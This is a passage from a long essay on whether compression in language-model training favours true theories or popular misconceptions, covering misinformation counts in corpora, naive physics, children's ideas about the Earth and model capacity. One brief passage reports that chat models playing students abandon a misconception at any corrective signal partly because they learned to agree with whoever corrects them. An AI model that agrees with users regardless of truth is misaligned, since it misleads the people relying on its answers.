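All of this assumes that misconceptions are frequent in the text that models learn from. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) estimated how frequent a few medical ones are in *Diagnosing our datasets*. They chose 12 disputed or debunked claims and searched three open training corpora for documents containing both of a claim's keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism". For each claim, they sampled documents in which the keywords appeared close together and had GPT-4o judge whether each document supported the claim, opposed it or did neither.

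The table gives their results for seven of the claims in Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. The last column follows from the two before it and is not in their paper.

| Claim | Documents in support | Share in support | Documents against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccines and autism | 46,000 | 31% | about 102,000 |
| Ivermectin and COVID | 27,000 | 30% | about 63,000 |
| Gerson therapy (a special diet) and cancer | 7,200 | 52% | about 6,600 |
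| 5G and COVID | 7,000 | 13% | about 47,000 |
| Fluoride and cancer | 5,000 | 61% | about 3,200 |
| Magnet therapy and arthritis | 330 | 66% | about 170 |
| Vaccines and microchips | 330 | 4% | about 7,900 |

These figures are rough because Jia and colleagues examined at most 100 documents in detail for each claim, relied on another model's judgement, and found many duplicates. Even so, every claim in the table is common enough that storing it saves more bits than it uses. If a claim takes 100 bits to store and saves 10 bits per document, the 330 documents that support magnet therapy save 3,300 bits, and the 46,000 that link vaccines to autism save 460,000. I expect everyday misconceptions about mirrors and knuckles to be common too, but comparable counts are hard to find.

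The table also supports the usual reply to the rebuttal, that people often mention a misconception to correct it. Corrections outnumber endorsements by about two to one for vaccines and autism, and by more than twenty to one for microchips. A model trained on this text would learn the claim together with its correction.

However, corrections do not make the misconception less useful to store, because knowing the claim also helps a model predict the corrections, as with the debunked herbal remedy. If a correction saves as many bits as an endorsement, about 96% of the bits saved by storing the microchip story come from text by people who reject it. Corrections do change what the model predicts when a neutral question raises the claim.

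The share of documents that support a false claim matters more here than the number. If a model relies only on how often writers take each side and gives the more common answer, it will deny that vaccines cause autism, even though 46,000 documents say they do, and affirm that magnets help arthritis, even though only 330 documents say so. Jia and colleagues found roughly this pattern in models with open training data, whose errors tracked the share of supporting documents more closely than the number. Fluoride and magnet therapy had the highest shares, and none of the three models they checked (Alpaca, OLMo Instruct and Flan T5) denied either claim. With only 12 claims, the correlation is suggestive at best. But it is what one would expect from a system that follows the majority of writers, and it is some evidence against the view that compression will find the truth when most writers are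 wrong.

The wording of the question also matters. When Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models whether there was any evidence for a claim, 85% of the answers denied it and 10% supported it. When they asked how one thing causes or treats another, which takes the claim for granted, denials fell to 54% and support rose to 31%. For example, all four models answered that there was no reliable evidence that chelation therapy, a treatment for metal poisoning, works against cancer. But when asked how it treats cancer, Flan T5 answered that it is used for cancer. A question that presupposes a claim is evidence about who is writing, and a model that uses source labels will adjust its answer accordingly.

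Those labels should take fairly few bits to encode for medical claims. In Dolma, the documents supporting false medical claims came mostly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few were research papers or posts on forums for clinicians. Recognising a research paper therefore gives a model a good clue to which side the paper will take, though the clue isn't perfect in either direction. About 17% of the Dolma documents that took a side on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine opposed the true claim that it is safe and effective, mainly on the basis of personal anecdotes.

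Counts like these cannot show what corrections do to a model, because the claims differ in many other ways. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) comes closer with an experiment on Facebook posts about deliberately lit fires. The true number of charges was 24, and the false figure was 183. The researchers trained some models on the false posts, some on corrected material and some on neutral text. They then asked each model for the number and checked whether its answer would lead to the right decision at thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true number.

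| Training material | Wrong decisions out of 96 |
| --- | --- |
| False posts | 86 |
| Neutral text | 68 |
| Corrected material | 48 |

Corrections helped, since these models did better than the ones that had seen neither the posts nor a correction. But these models were still wrong half the time, and no model in any group gave the true number at the end of training.

The models that saw the false posts also forgot the exact figure. As training went on, the number of replies giving 183 fell from 22 out of 48 to 3, while wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86. The models had kept the idea that the number was large and lost the number itself. Bartlett's readers did much the same with his story, and in both cases the part that survived takes fewer bits. (Some of the upward drift had another cause, because the models trained on neutral text often answered 133.)

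The other reply to the rebuttal is that a misconception adds to the bits needed to encode any text in the corpus that contradicts it. A later section covers experiments on this effect. A model that always predicted a link between vaccines and autism would encode a large medical literature inefficiently, unless it used source labels to confine the belief to writers who share it. The belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck would add few bits, because hardly anyone has written about what later happened to people who broke mirrors.

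## Coherent naive theories and fragmented intuitions

The belief that magnets help arthritis is mostly independent of a person's other beliefs, but beliefs about how things move may be connected. Someone who thinks that a thrown ball carries a force from the thrower's hand will probably make the same mistake about arrows, golf balls and coins. Wrong answers that all follow from one consistent false rule are coherent errors, and like the dropped carry they take few bits to encode. But people's mistaken ideas might instead be a loose collection of intuitions, each of which comes to mind only in some situations. A model would then have to store every intuition along with the conditions that trigger it. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly using evidence of what children and students believe about physics.

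### Is there an intuitive theory of motion?

In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects, including a ball rolling out of a curved tube lying flat. Once outside the tube, the ball travels in a straight line because nothing pushes it sideways any more, but many students drew a path that kept curving. They reported that over half of the students had striking misconceptions about motion, including many who had taken physics courses.

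Michael McCloskey argued in 1983 that such answers come from a theory, which he stated in two sentences. Setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, that keeps it moving. The impetus gradually fades, so the object slows down and stops. On this view, a ball in a curved tube picks up a curved impetus, and its path straightens out only as the impetus fades. Jean Buridan taught a very similar theory in the fourteenth century. *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force* (diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly, 2004) cites McCloskey's statement as an example of how briefly a coherent naive theory can be described.

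*The Changing Meanings of Force* (Ioannides and Vosniadou, 2002) describes several other tasks that produce similar answers. John Clement asked 34 first-year engineering students to draw the forces on a coin tossed straight up. If we ignore the air, the only force is gravity. Only 12% of the students got this right, and 90% of the others added an upward force, which they described in terms such as "the force of the throw". Laurence Viennot showed students a drawing of six balls thrown by a juggler, each at a different point in its flight. More than half said that the forces on the balls differed, with more force on the faster balls. Many said that no force acted on a ball at the top of its path. All of these answers follow from one false rule, that the force on an object rises and falls with its speed.

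The physicist and education researcher Andrea diSessa holds the opposing view, which he calls "knowledge in pieces". He thinks intuitive physics consists largely of hundreds or thousands of small schemas, which he calls phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. One of them is that more effort produces more result. These schemas seem so obvious that people see no need to explain them. According to diSessa and colleagues, the impetus theory consists of about half a dozen p-prims that work together in a few situations but often don't in others.

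There is a fair amount of evidence that people make different predictions about situations with the same physics. Michael Ranney asked people to predict the paths of a pendulum bob released in mid-swing and a trapeze artist who lets go. The physics is the same, but only 20% gave matching predictions. Even when people said the two situations were fundamentally similar, only 31% of their drawings matched. Other researchers found that people who are told the curved tube is a garden hose tend to predict, correctly, that the water will come out straight. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) concluded that beliefs about thrown balls bear little resemblance to medieval physics. In their account, people project their own intentions onto the ball, or feel that they still have some power over it while it is close.

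What people say also differs from what they do. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* describes an experiment in which people were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball coming out of the tube. According to the abstract, this suggests that perception and action use different methods. A corpus contains what people say about balls but very little about how they catch them. When Tony Anderson and colleagues varied the details of McCloskey's tasks in 1992, students' predictions changed with the situation but their explanations stayed fairly consistent. If that holds generally, written physics may be more coherent than the intuitions behind it, since people write down more explanations than predicted paths.

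### Counting the rules for a ball

A small example shows how these accounts compare in length. It uses three questions: which forces act on a tossed ball as it rises, what path a ball takes after leaving a curved tube, and what path water takes after leaving a curved hose. Suppose naive writers answer that the force of the throw is still pushing the tossed ball up, that the ball from the tube curves, and that the water goes straight. Accurate writers answer that only gravity acts on the tossed ball, and that the ball from the tube and the water both go straight.

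Newton's account needs four rules:

- An object with no net force on it keeps its speed and direction.
- A force changes an object's velocity in the direction of the force.
- Things push on each other only while they touch.
- Gravity pulls everything down all the time.

In diSessa's account of the expert explanation, gravity alone reduces the tossed ball's upward velocity to zero at the peak and then accelerates it downwards.

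The impetus account also needs four rules:

- Launching an object gives it an impetus along the path it was following, whether curved or straight.
- Impetus fades.
- Gravity pulls everything down.
- The object goes where the stronger influence takes it.

A fragmented set of intuitions might have six pieces: thrown things keep the push they were given, pushes die away, unsupported things fall, the stronger influence prevails, balls moving in a curve keep curving, and water shoots out straight. Each piece also needs a trigger, such as the presence of a hose for the last one.

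Each rule, piece or trigger counts as one item. An exception counts as two because it must include both a situation and the answer.

| Starting point of the description | Naive answers only | Accurate answers only | Both sets of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newton's rules | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Impetus rules | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Six pieces with triggers | 12 | 16 | 16 |

If the corpus contained only naive writers, the impetus theory would give a shorter description than the truth. Newton's rules need exceptions for the toss and the tube, while the impetus rules need one only for the hose. If the corpus contains both kinds of writer, Newton's rules win by two items, and the hose accounts for the whole difference. Had the naive writers said that water curves too, both descriptions would have taken ten items. Any departure from the impetus rules has this effect, even if it leads to another wrong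 answer, as long as the accurate writers stick to Newton. So incoherence among mistaken people helps the truth, because it makes the false theory a worse starting point. (A later section covers networks trained on answers from a single consistent false rule, where the truth doesn't get this help.)

Describing the answers with separate pieces seems to take many items here because there are only three questions. If naive writers departed from the impetus rules on three more questions that the six pieces already covered, both descriptions of their answers would take 12 items. The totals also depend on how finely one divides rules such as Newton's laws. However the rules are divided, both theories predict that a tossed ball will rise, stop and fall, so a compressor can't identify the right theory from ordinary descriptions of how balls fly. It needs text about forces, or about less familiar cases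 such as the tube.

### What pupils mean by force

The most direct test of coherence is whether one person's answers to many questions fit a single theory. Ioannides and Vosniadou interviewed 105 pupils aged 4 to 16 at a school in Thessaloniki. Each pupil answered 27 questions about drawings of stones and balloons lying on the ground, standing on a hilltop, falling, flying through the air or resisting someone's push. A typical question was whether there was a force on the stone, and why.

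The researchers worked out how a pupil with a given idea of force would answer each set of questions, then looked for pupils whose answers fitted. They could assign 93 of the 105 pupils, or 88.6%, to one of seven meanings of force. The youngest pupils tended to treat force as something that big, heavy things have, much like strength. By about age 12, most saw it as something an object acquires when set moving, which is close to impetus. School physics did not replace this idea. Sixteen of the 30 oldest pupils mentioned gravity but still thought a thrown stone carried an extra force from the hand.

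Encoding pupils' answers by the meaning each pupil held makes the code much shorter. If we treat 20 of the questions as yes-or-no and the 7 comparisons as a choice of three, a pupil's answers take up to 31 bits to encode. Naming the pupil's meaning takes about 2.7 bits on average, given how common each meaning was. Writing out all the answers of the 12 pupils who fitted none of the meanings raises the average to about 6 bits, plus one copy of the rules for the seven meanings. The real reduction is smaller, because pupils scored as having the same meaning could still differ on some answers. Ioannides and Vosniadou had also expected only four meanings and added combinations of them after seeing the data, and each addition makes the model longer.

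diSessa and colleagues then tried to repeat the study with 30 children, from preschool to high school, whom they interviewed in English. They used ten sets of questions based on the same situations. They ignored the children's explanations, which should have made it easier for a child to fit one of the meanings. Only 5 of the 30 fitted exactly, and all five had the loosest meaning, gravity combined with other forces. After leaving out the preschoolers and allowing two misses in ten, the researchers could place 10 of the remaining 21.

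To check whether these children had coherent ideas that nobody had thought of, diSessa and colleagues compared the children's answers with one another, again allowing two misses. They found 11 matching pairs. They would have expected at least 55 if every child had held one of seven meanings, and practically none if the children had answered at random. They estimated that the 30 children's answers contained 15 to 20 different patterns, or about one for every two children, so a list of the patterns would be nearly as long as a list of the answers.

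The researchers also asked about real objects, choosing situations that the seven meanings do not distinguish. A ball whirling on a string and a ball running round inside a circular tube are the same problem in Newtonian physics, but 12 of 18 pupils said the forces were different. About half of the school-age pupils saw a force in a ringing bell, and some described it as spreading outwards through the air, which fits none of the seven meanings. When asked about one block leaning on another, eight pupils grouped under the gravity meaning gave seven different patterns of answers. diSessa and colleagues concluded that pupils' ideas are "not random and chaotic; but neither are they simply described and strongly systematic".

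Some of the answers would be hard to compress under any theory. Four of the 21 school-age pupils changed their answer when the interviewer repeated a question later in the session. At that rate, encoding a pupil's second answer to a yes-or-no question would take about 0.7 bits, even if the first answer were known.

The replication was small, and language may explain part of the disagreement. Ioannides and Vosniadou point out that the Greek word *dynamis* covers strength and power as well as force. *Students' ideas about scientific concepts* tests a stronger version of this idea, that pupils who seem to have a theory of force are just using the word in its everyday senses. If that is right, a language model needs hardly any extra bits to encode the naive theory, since it has to learn those senses anyway.

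Later studies in several countries did not settle whether pupils hold coherent theories or fragmented intuitions. Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring sources of variation in studies of knowledge structure coherence*, found no difference between pupils in two Turkish cities, but earlier studies in the series had found differences between every city and country they compared. Pupils' consistency and the meanings of force they favour seem to depend on who they are and where they went to school. A model of text from many countries would then need to encode several naive theories of force, along with clues to which one a writer holds.

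### The shape of the Earth

The same dispute has run for longer over children's ideas about the Earth. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, interviewed 60 American primary-school children, asking them to draw the Earth and to say, for example, whether someone who kept walking would come to an edge. They then looked for a single model of the Earth that could produce all of a child's answers. *How Children Learn the Earth Isn’t Flat* summarises the results:

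| Model of the Earth | Children |
| --- | --- |
| Sphere | 23 |
| Hollow sphere with people on a flat area inside | 12 |
| Two Earths, a flat one underfoot and a round one in the sky | 8 |
| Sphere with flattened areas where people live | 4 |
| Flat | 2 |
| No consistent model | 11 |

Vosniadou and Brewer argue that children start from a flat Earth and build the stranger models to reconcile that belief with what adults tell them. In the hollow Earth model, the planet is round but people live on a flat area inside it, so no one falls off. Coherent models like this are not necessarily short. A description of the hollow Earth has to include both the sphere and the flat area, so it may well take as many bits as a description of a round Earth on which "down" means towards the centre.

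Critics suspected that the research method had created the children's mental models. Jarrett (2005), in *What on Earth…?*, notes that a child might draw a flat Earth simply because it is easier to draw. In 2004, Michael Siegal and colleagues tested children in Australia and England with direct questions and solid models. Many answers fit a round Earth that people can live on all over, and the Australian children, who learn about this earlier, usually did better. In *Is the world round or flat?*, 59 children aged 6 to 8 and 33 adults answered multiple-choice questions and chose among solid models. Even the youngest children preferred the scientific answers.

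*Children's representations of the earth*, by Panagiotaki, Nobes and Banerjee, tests whether researchers disagree because some use open questions and others fixed options, and because some use drawings and others solid models. Some of the best evidence that the task matters comes from adults. In 2007 Gavin Nobes and Georgia Panagiotaki gave 350 adults a drawing task that other researchers had given to five-year-olds. Fewer than half drew a scientifically correct picture, and 15% produced drawings that researchers would have taken as signs of a naive model in a child, though presumably few of those adults believed that the earth is a disc.

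In the continuing debate, Nobes, Frede and Panagiotaki (2022) point out that supporters of mental models treat even seemingly contradictory answers as expressions of a single model. For example, a child who calls the Earth both flat and round is consistent if the child believes in two Earths, one flat and one round. Some children may believe this. But a researcher who adds a new model whenever answers conflict moves bits from the description of the data to the description of the model, and the total may not get any shorter.

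I think the critics have the better case on the Earth, and diSessa and colleagues have at least shown that the seven meanings of force do not carry over to new questions. If so, few people hold a false theory as consistent as the one in Krestnikov's rebuttal, where the false rule is about as short as the true one. This removes only part of the rebuttal, because fragments can also take little space to store.

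### Shared fragments

A model needs to store a fragment and its trigger only once, however many people share it, just as with a popular misconception. A billion-parameter model that holds two bits per parameter would use 0.02% of its capacity to store 2,000 fragments of 200 bits each. It therefore has plenty of room for a fragmented naive physics, even though Newton's is a much better theory.

Tests of mechanics suggest that students share many fragments. The most widely used is the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test from 1992. According to *Extending Modified Module Analysis to Include Correct Responses* (2020), each of its 30 questions has one correct answer and four wrong ones that its designers wrote to attract students with common misconceptions. *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* (2013) counts a misconception as strong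 if more than a third of students in an introductory course choose it, and finds that many questions have a wrong answer that large numbers of students still choose after the course.

*Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (Diener, Frick and Kriek, 2026) measures in bits how much students share the same wrong answers. It compares the entropy of a class's wrong answers with the entropy expected if students had picked among the wrong options at random. In one of its made-up examples, 4 of 20 students answer correctly and 16 choose wrong options. If all 16 choose the same one, identifying each student's wrong answer takes no bits. If they spread evenly over four wrong options, it takes two bits per student, or 32 in total.

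Diener and colleagues applied the measure to a standard mechanics test whose misconceptions other researchers had already documented through interviews. On the questions where wrong answers were least random, most of the mistaken students chose the option matching the documented misconception. Other researchers had already flagged the questions where wrong answers were most random as unreliable. These results don't show that any one student is consistent from question to question, because a fragment that everybody shares would concentrate the answers to a single question, and reduce the bits needed to encode them, just as much as a shared theory would.

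### When the truth is the longer theory

Newton's laws are themselves an approximation. The theories that replaced them, relativity and quantum mechanics, take far more mathematics to describe and barely improve predictions in everyday cases. A clock in a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour runs slow by about four parts in a million billion, so storing relativity doesn't help a model predict ordinary text about driving. Storing these theories is still useful because people write about them, and because they help with text on particle accelerators or satellite navigation.

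A naive rule can compress text about a narrow enough subject better than Newton's laws can. Someone who pushes a box across a floor sees it stop soon after the push ends, and the rule that motion dies away covers this in a few words. Newton's account has to add friction, and air resistance for a ball or a bicycle. A corpus made up only of household descriptions might well be shorter to encode with the naive rule. The true laws make up for their extra length over a wider range of text, where the friction that stops the box also explains why brakes get hot.

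### Language models that answer as pupils

If a model has stored naive physics, it should be able to reproduce it when asked. Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023), in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, gave the Force Concept Inventory to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and compared its answers with those of 121 first-semester engineering students in Germany. Without a role to play, ChatGPT answered accurately. Its answers did not vary when the researchers told it to answer as a member of a particular group of students. When they instead gave it a particular preconception about forces to answer with, as a student might, its answers varied a good deal and resembled those of real students in some respects.

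The model could therefore produce the naive answers, but only when the prompt included a specific label. The description "a first-year student" was not enough, even though first-year students get many of these questions wrong. One likely reason is that developers had trained ChatGPT to give correct answers, and a weak hint about the speaker didn't outweigh that training. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may respond differently to the same prompts.

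Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the mistake themselves. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) describes AI "peers" for physics students. The model receives a prompt with a question and a wrong option, and must argue for that option with plausible but false reasoning, in the role of a junior university student. It only has to defend one error, whereas a model that simulates a pupil also has to work out which other errors go with it. The models that Chen and colleagues tested on algebra were poor at that even when given the misconception.

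Simulated misconceptions also tend not to last. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that models playing a student drop the misconception at any corrective signal and work out the answer from their own stored knowledge. Real pupils are more stubborn. In the Greek study, they still attributed an extra force to a thrown stone after years of physics lessons. Models would be expected to drop misconceptions this easily if they stored the right answer as a default and the misconception as a departure from it. But a model that stored the two answers side by side could behave the same way, because chat models have also learned to agree with people who correct them.

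## When a truer model repays its length

Newton's laws take more bits to write down than the rule that moving objects slow to a stop. They belong in the shortest description of a corpus only if they save more than those extra bits on the text they help to predict. Suppose a truer model is D bits longer than the alternative and saves an average of s bits on each relevant statement. After n such statements it has saved n × s bits, so it gives the shorter total once n exceeds D/s. A model that takes 10,000 extra bits and saves half a bit per statement breaks even at 20,000 relevant statements.

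This number is the break-even frequency. A misconception that takes 100 bits to store and saves 10 bits per mention breaks even after ten mentions. A theory can need far more mentions to break even than a misconception does, even if it saves many more bits in the end.

The average s has to include mistaken statements. Suppose the truer model saves one bit on every accurate statement and uses one extra bit on every mistaken one. If 75% of the statements are accurate, s is 0.5 and the model needs 20,000 statements to make up for its extra length, as before. If only 55% are accurate, s falls to 0.1 and it needs 100,000. Below 50%, s is negative, and the truer model never makes up for its extra length unless it can also predict who will be wrong.

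Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij found a similar delay with real text in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008). They encoded Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with two crude models. One predicted each character from the character before it, and the other used the two before it, so it had to learn many more probabilities. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters, by which point its encoding was some 40,000 bits shorter. After that the richer model predicted better, but its total encoding did not become the shorter one until about 310,000 characters.

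For 210,000 characters, the richer model predicted better but still had the longer total code. The usual Bayesian way of combining the two models keeps following the simpler one throughout that stretch. Van Erven and his co-authors designed a method that switches almost as soon as the richer model starts to predict better. Gradient descent doesn't keep a running total of the bits used so far either, so a network might adopt a truer model somewhat before that model's total code becomes the shorter one.

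### From shortcut to fact to speaker

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Tom Marty and colleagues extend this calculation to any set of candidate models. They assume that a learner picks the model p with the smallest value of

L(p) + N × E[D_KL(p*ₓ ‖ pₓ)]

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and N is the number of training examples. For an input x, such as an image, p*ₓ gives the actual probabilities of the possible labels and pₓ gives the probabilities the model predicts. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the redundancy per label, which is the number of extra bits needed because the predicted probabilities differ from the actual ones. If one of two labels has a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.53 bits. E is the average over all inputs. The formula leaves out the entropy of the labels because it adds the same amount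 to every candidate's total.

Plotted against N, each candidate is a straight line that starts at L(p) and rises by the candidate's average divergence with each example. A simple but inaccurate model starts low and rises steeply. Two models' lines cross where N equals the difference in their lengths divided by the difference in their divergences, which is again D/s.

Marty and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST, a set of tinted images of handwritten digits. A network had to tell whether each digit was 5 or higher. The images came from two made-up environments. In one, high digits were red and low ones green, and in the other the colours were reversed.

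In the first test, three quarters of the images came from the same environment. Colour alone therefore gave the right label 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits per label to encode. The shape of the digit always gave the right label, but shapes are harder to learn. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape.

In the second test, the two environments were equally common, which made colour useless on its own. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so even a perfect reading of the shape left 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. Each image carried a small watermark, one of 50 patterns used only in its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out the environment and then read the label from the colour without error. Networks trained on a moderate number of images relied on shape, the only feature that would still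 work in a new environment. Those trained on many images relied on the watermark and colour instead.

To predict when these switches would happen, the researchers estimated L(p) for each feature by training networks on images in which only that feature was informative. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it was less reliable, and started using the watermark later when there were more patterns to memorise.

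These were small networks on a toy problem, with features that separate neatly. The measure of length also limits the conclusion, because L(p) came from a prequential code and so reflects how slowly the same kind of network learns a feature on its own. The match shows that learning speed in isolation predicts which feature will win when several compete, a weaker result than showing that networks search for short programs. In a rough parallel from language, *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) reports that BabyBERTa, a small language model, needed thousands of example sentences to learn a rule for moving words around, but only a few hundred for a simpler rule.

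The experiment did not involve true and false statements, so applying it to a corpus is only an analogy. The popular answer corresponds to the colour, the fact to the digit's shape, and the kind of writer to the environment. With little text, the best code may predict only the popular answer. With more, including the facts saves more bits than it takes. With enough text, the best code also models the mistaken writers, because recognising them saves bits whenever they write. If a model of one such group takes 5,000 bits and saves 0.1 bits per statement, it makes up for its length after 50,000 statements, which is not many in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

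In one respect, the analogy understates the case for truth. In the images, the environment and the colour together determined the label, so a network could stop using the digit. In text, a model can't predict which city a careful writer will name as the capital of Australia from the writer's carefulness alone. A model that predicts both careful and careless writers has to keep the fact and also represent which kind of writer it is predicting.

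### What a limited model stores first

The break-even formula allows the model to be as long as it likes, but a real network has a fixed size. The Kolmogorov structure function describes the best possible code under such a limit. For data X and a budget of α bits for the model, it is

h_X(α) = min{−log₂ P_M(X) : K(P_M) ≤ α}

The formula gives the number of bits needed to encode the data under the model M that assigns the data the highest probability, among all models that can be described in at most α bits.

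Pan and colleagues use this function to explain the order in which language models learn. When only a few bits are available, the best model encodes grammar, which helps with every sentence. With more bits, it adds widely repeated facts and then rarer ones. Eventually only randomness is left, such as a writer's choice between two ways of phrasing the same fact, and each extra bit in the model then shortens the encoded data by at most one bit. Isolated slips are also left until this stage, but the best model adds a popular misconception much earlier, along with facts that people mention about as often.

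Pan and colleagues treat knowledge as a list of separate items and look for the best way to divide C bits of capacity among them. If item i has frequency pᵢ and the model uses mᵢ bits for it, the best division minimises the sum of pᵢ × Dᵢ(mᵢ), where Dᵢ(mᵢ) is the excess code length that remains for that item. Their theorem covers frequencies that follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do. Suppose the second most common item is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on. Doubling the capacity then roughly doubles the number of items worth learning, so the rarest of them is about a quarter as frequent as the rarest before. The total excess roughly halves.

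Their experiments on invented biographies are consistent with this explanation. Each model failed to learn facts that appeared below a threshold frequency, even after thorough training, and larger models had lower thresholds. When every biography was equally common, the loss stayed nearly flat as models grew, until it dropped sharply at a critical size.

The theory ranks items by frequency because it assumes that knowing one item doesn't help the model predict another. That assumption fits birthdays. But the compression argument relies most on a different case, which the assumption leaves out, in which a single theory helps predict many different statements.

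### How many bits a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by training models on facts whose information content they knew exactly. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, choosing each person's details at random. A date of birth takes 16 bits, and adding the birthplace, university, subject and employer brings the total to about 47. (The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but that followed from the employer and so added nothing per person.)

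After training presented each fact 1,000 times, models across a wide range of sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 presentations, they stored about 1 bit. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits did not reduce the models' capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

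Later estimates vary with what the model has to store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts published estimates at 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.0 for an adapter, a small set of parameters added to a trained model.

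The exact constant matters little for the compression argument. On any of these estimates, a model can easily store popular misconceptions but cannot store all 58 bits of unpredicted text that a typical training run supplies per parameter.

Limited capacity seems to lead models to learn general rules. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised passages until their capacity was full. As the amount of text grew beyond that, they stored less about individual passages and more about patterns that also applied to new text. Those patterns include popular myths as well as the rules of addition.

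Capacity also depends on what else is in the corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. At 100 presentations per fact, the junk reduced the useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of 20. At 1,000 presentations, the loss was a factor of 1.3. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 presentations to a factor of 2. A source label can therefore influence what a model stores, as well as what it predicts.

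### Facts that fit but go unlearned

A model may fail to learn facts even when it has plenty of capacity to store them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with the Pythia architecture and 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on invented biographies mixed with web text. They tested recall by checking whether a model correctly completed sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

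Models with 70 million parameters, trained on text that included 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing from them when biographies made up 25% of the text or less. Their accuracy began to climb only above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many biographies to learn, stayed near zero up to a 30% share and then reached 80% accuracy at a 40% share. At a fixed share, accuracy also stayed near zero until the model passed a certain size, then quickly rose above 60%.

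A lack of total capacity can't explain this. If each biography contains about 47 bits, like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used, all 320,000 contain about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model could hold 140 million bits.

The researchers kept the share at 20% and trained the smaller model for much longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy was still near zero, so lack of repetition doesn't explain the low accuracy either. As they lowered the share, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion at first, and then exponentially or even faster.

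Their explanation treats the model as a knapsack, with limited room for items of different value. Suppose biographies make up a share r of the corpus, and each fact comes up with probability p within that share. Giving one more bit of capacity to biographies lowers the average loss by r × p. Using that bit for web text instead lowers it by (1 − r) × v, where v is the loss reduction per bit from the most useful pattern the model hasn't yet learned. The best model gives capacity to biographies only when r × p is larger than (1 − r) × v.

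This explains the main findings. All the biographies are equally common, so they all become worth storing at the same point, and accuracy jumps. Longer training repeats the web text along with the biographies, so their relative value doesn't change. A larger model has already stored the most useful patterns in web text, so its v is lower and rarer facts become worth storing.

The account also predicts how quickly the threshold should fall as models grow. Gu and colleagues used the way loss on web text declines with model size M to calculate that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should be proportional to 1/M^1.283. They measured an exponent of 1.152, which means that a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

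Existing models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families show a similar trend. As the models grew, they could generally answer questions reliably about less popular subjects, though the popularity threshold fell at different rates in different families. The threshold was estimated using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training text.

If the knapsack account is right, a model might learn more facts from fewer biographies. Gu and colleagues tested this with a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million biographies. When they discarded almost half of the biographies and showed the rest more often, accuracy rose from near zero to about 40%. When they discarded slightly fewer, accuracy was still near zero.

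Brevity had a similar effect. The researchers supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with versions that gave only the name, date of birth and occupation, without increasing the total amount of biographical text. That made each fact about three times as frequent, and the model learned 20 times as many facts. This probably helps popular myths too, because a one-sentence claim can be repeated many times in the space of one careful explanation.

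Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this competition during training. They trained networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, some very rare, and proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as frequency times contribution to accuracy. Small networks learned a little each time a rare task appeared, then lost it as updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those updates were weak and didn't erase what the networks had learned about the rare task. The team saw the same pattern in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned new tasks that were both infrequent and complex, even though the smaller ones had enough parameters to represent a solution.

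### Rare truths with and without a theory

A scientific theory helps predict statements on many subjects, so its value depends on all of them together, while a birthday helps predict only the sentences that mention it. The next table uses invented numbers to compare four items that compete for the same capacity.

| Item | Bits to store | Times it helps | Bits saved each time | Bits saved per bit stored |
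| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common myth | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| General theory | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Rare truth that follows from the theory | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
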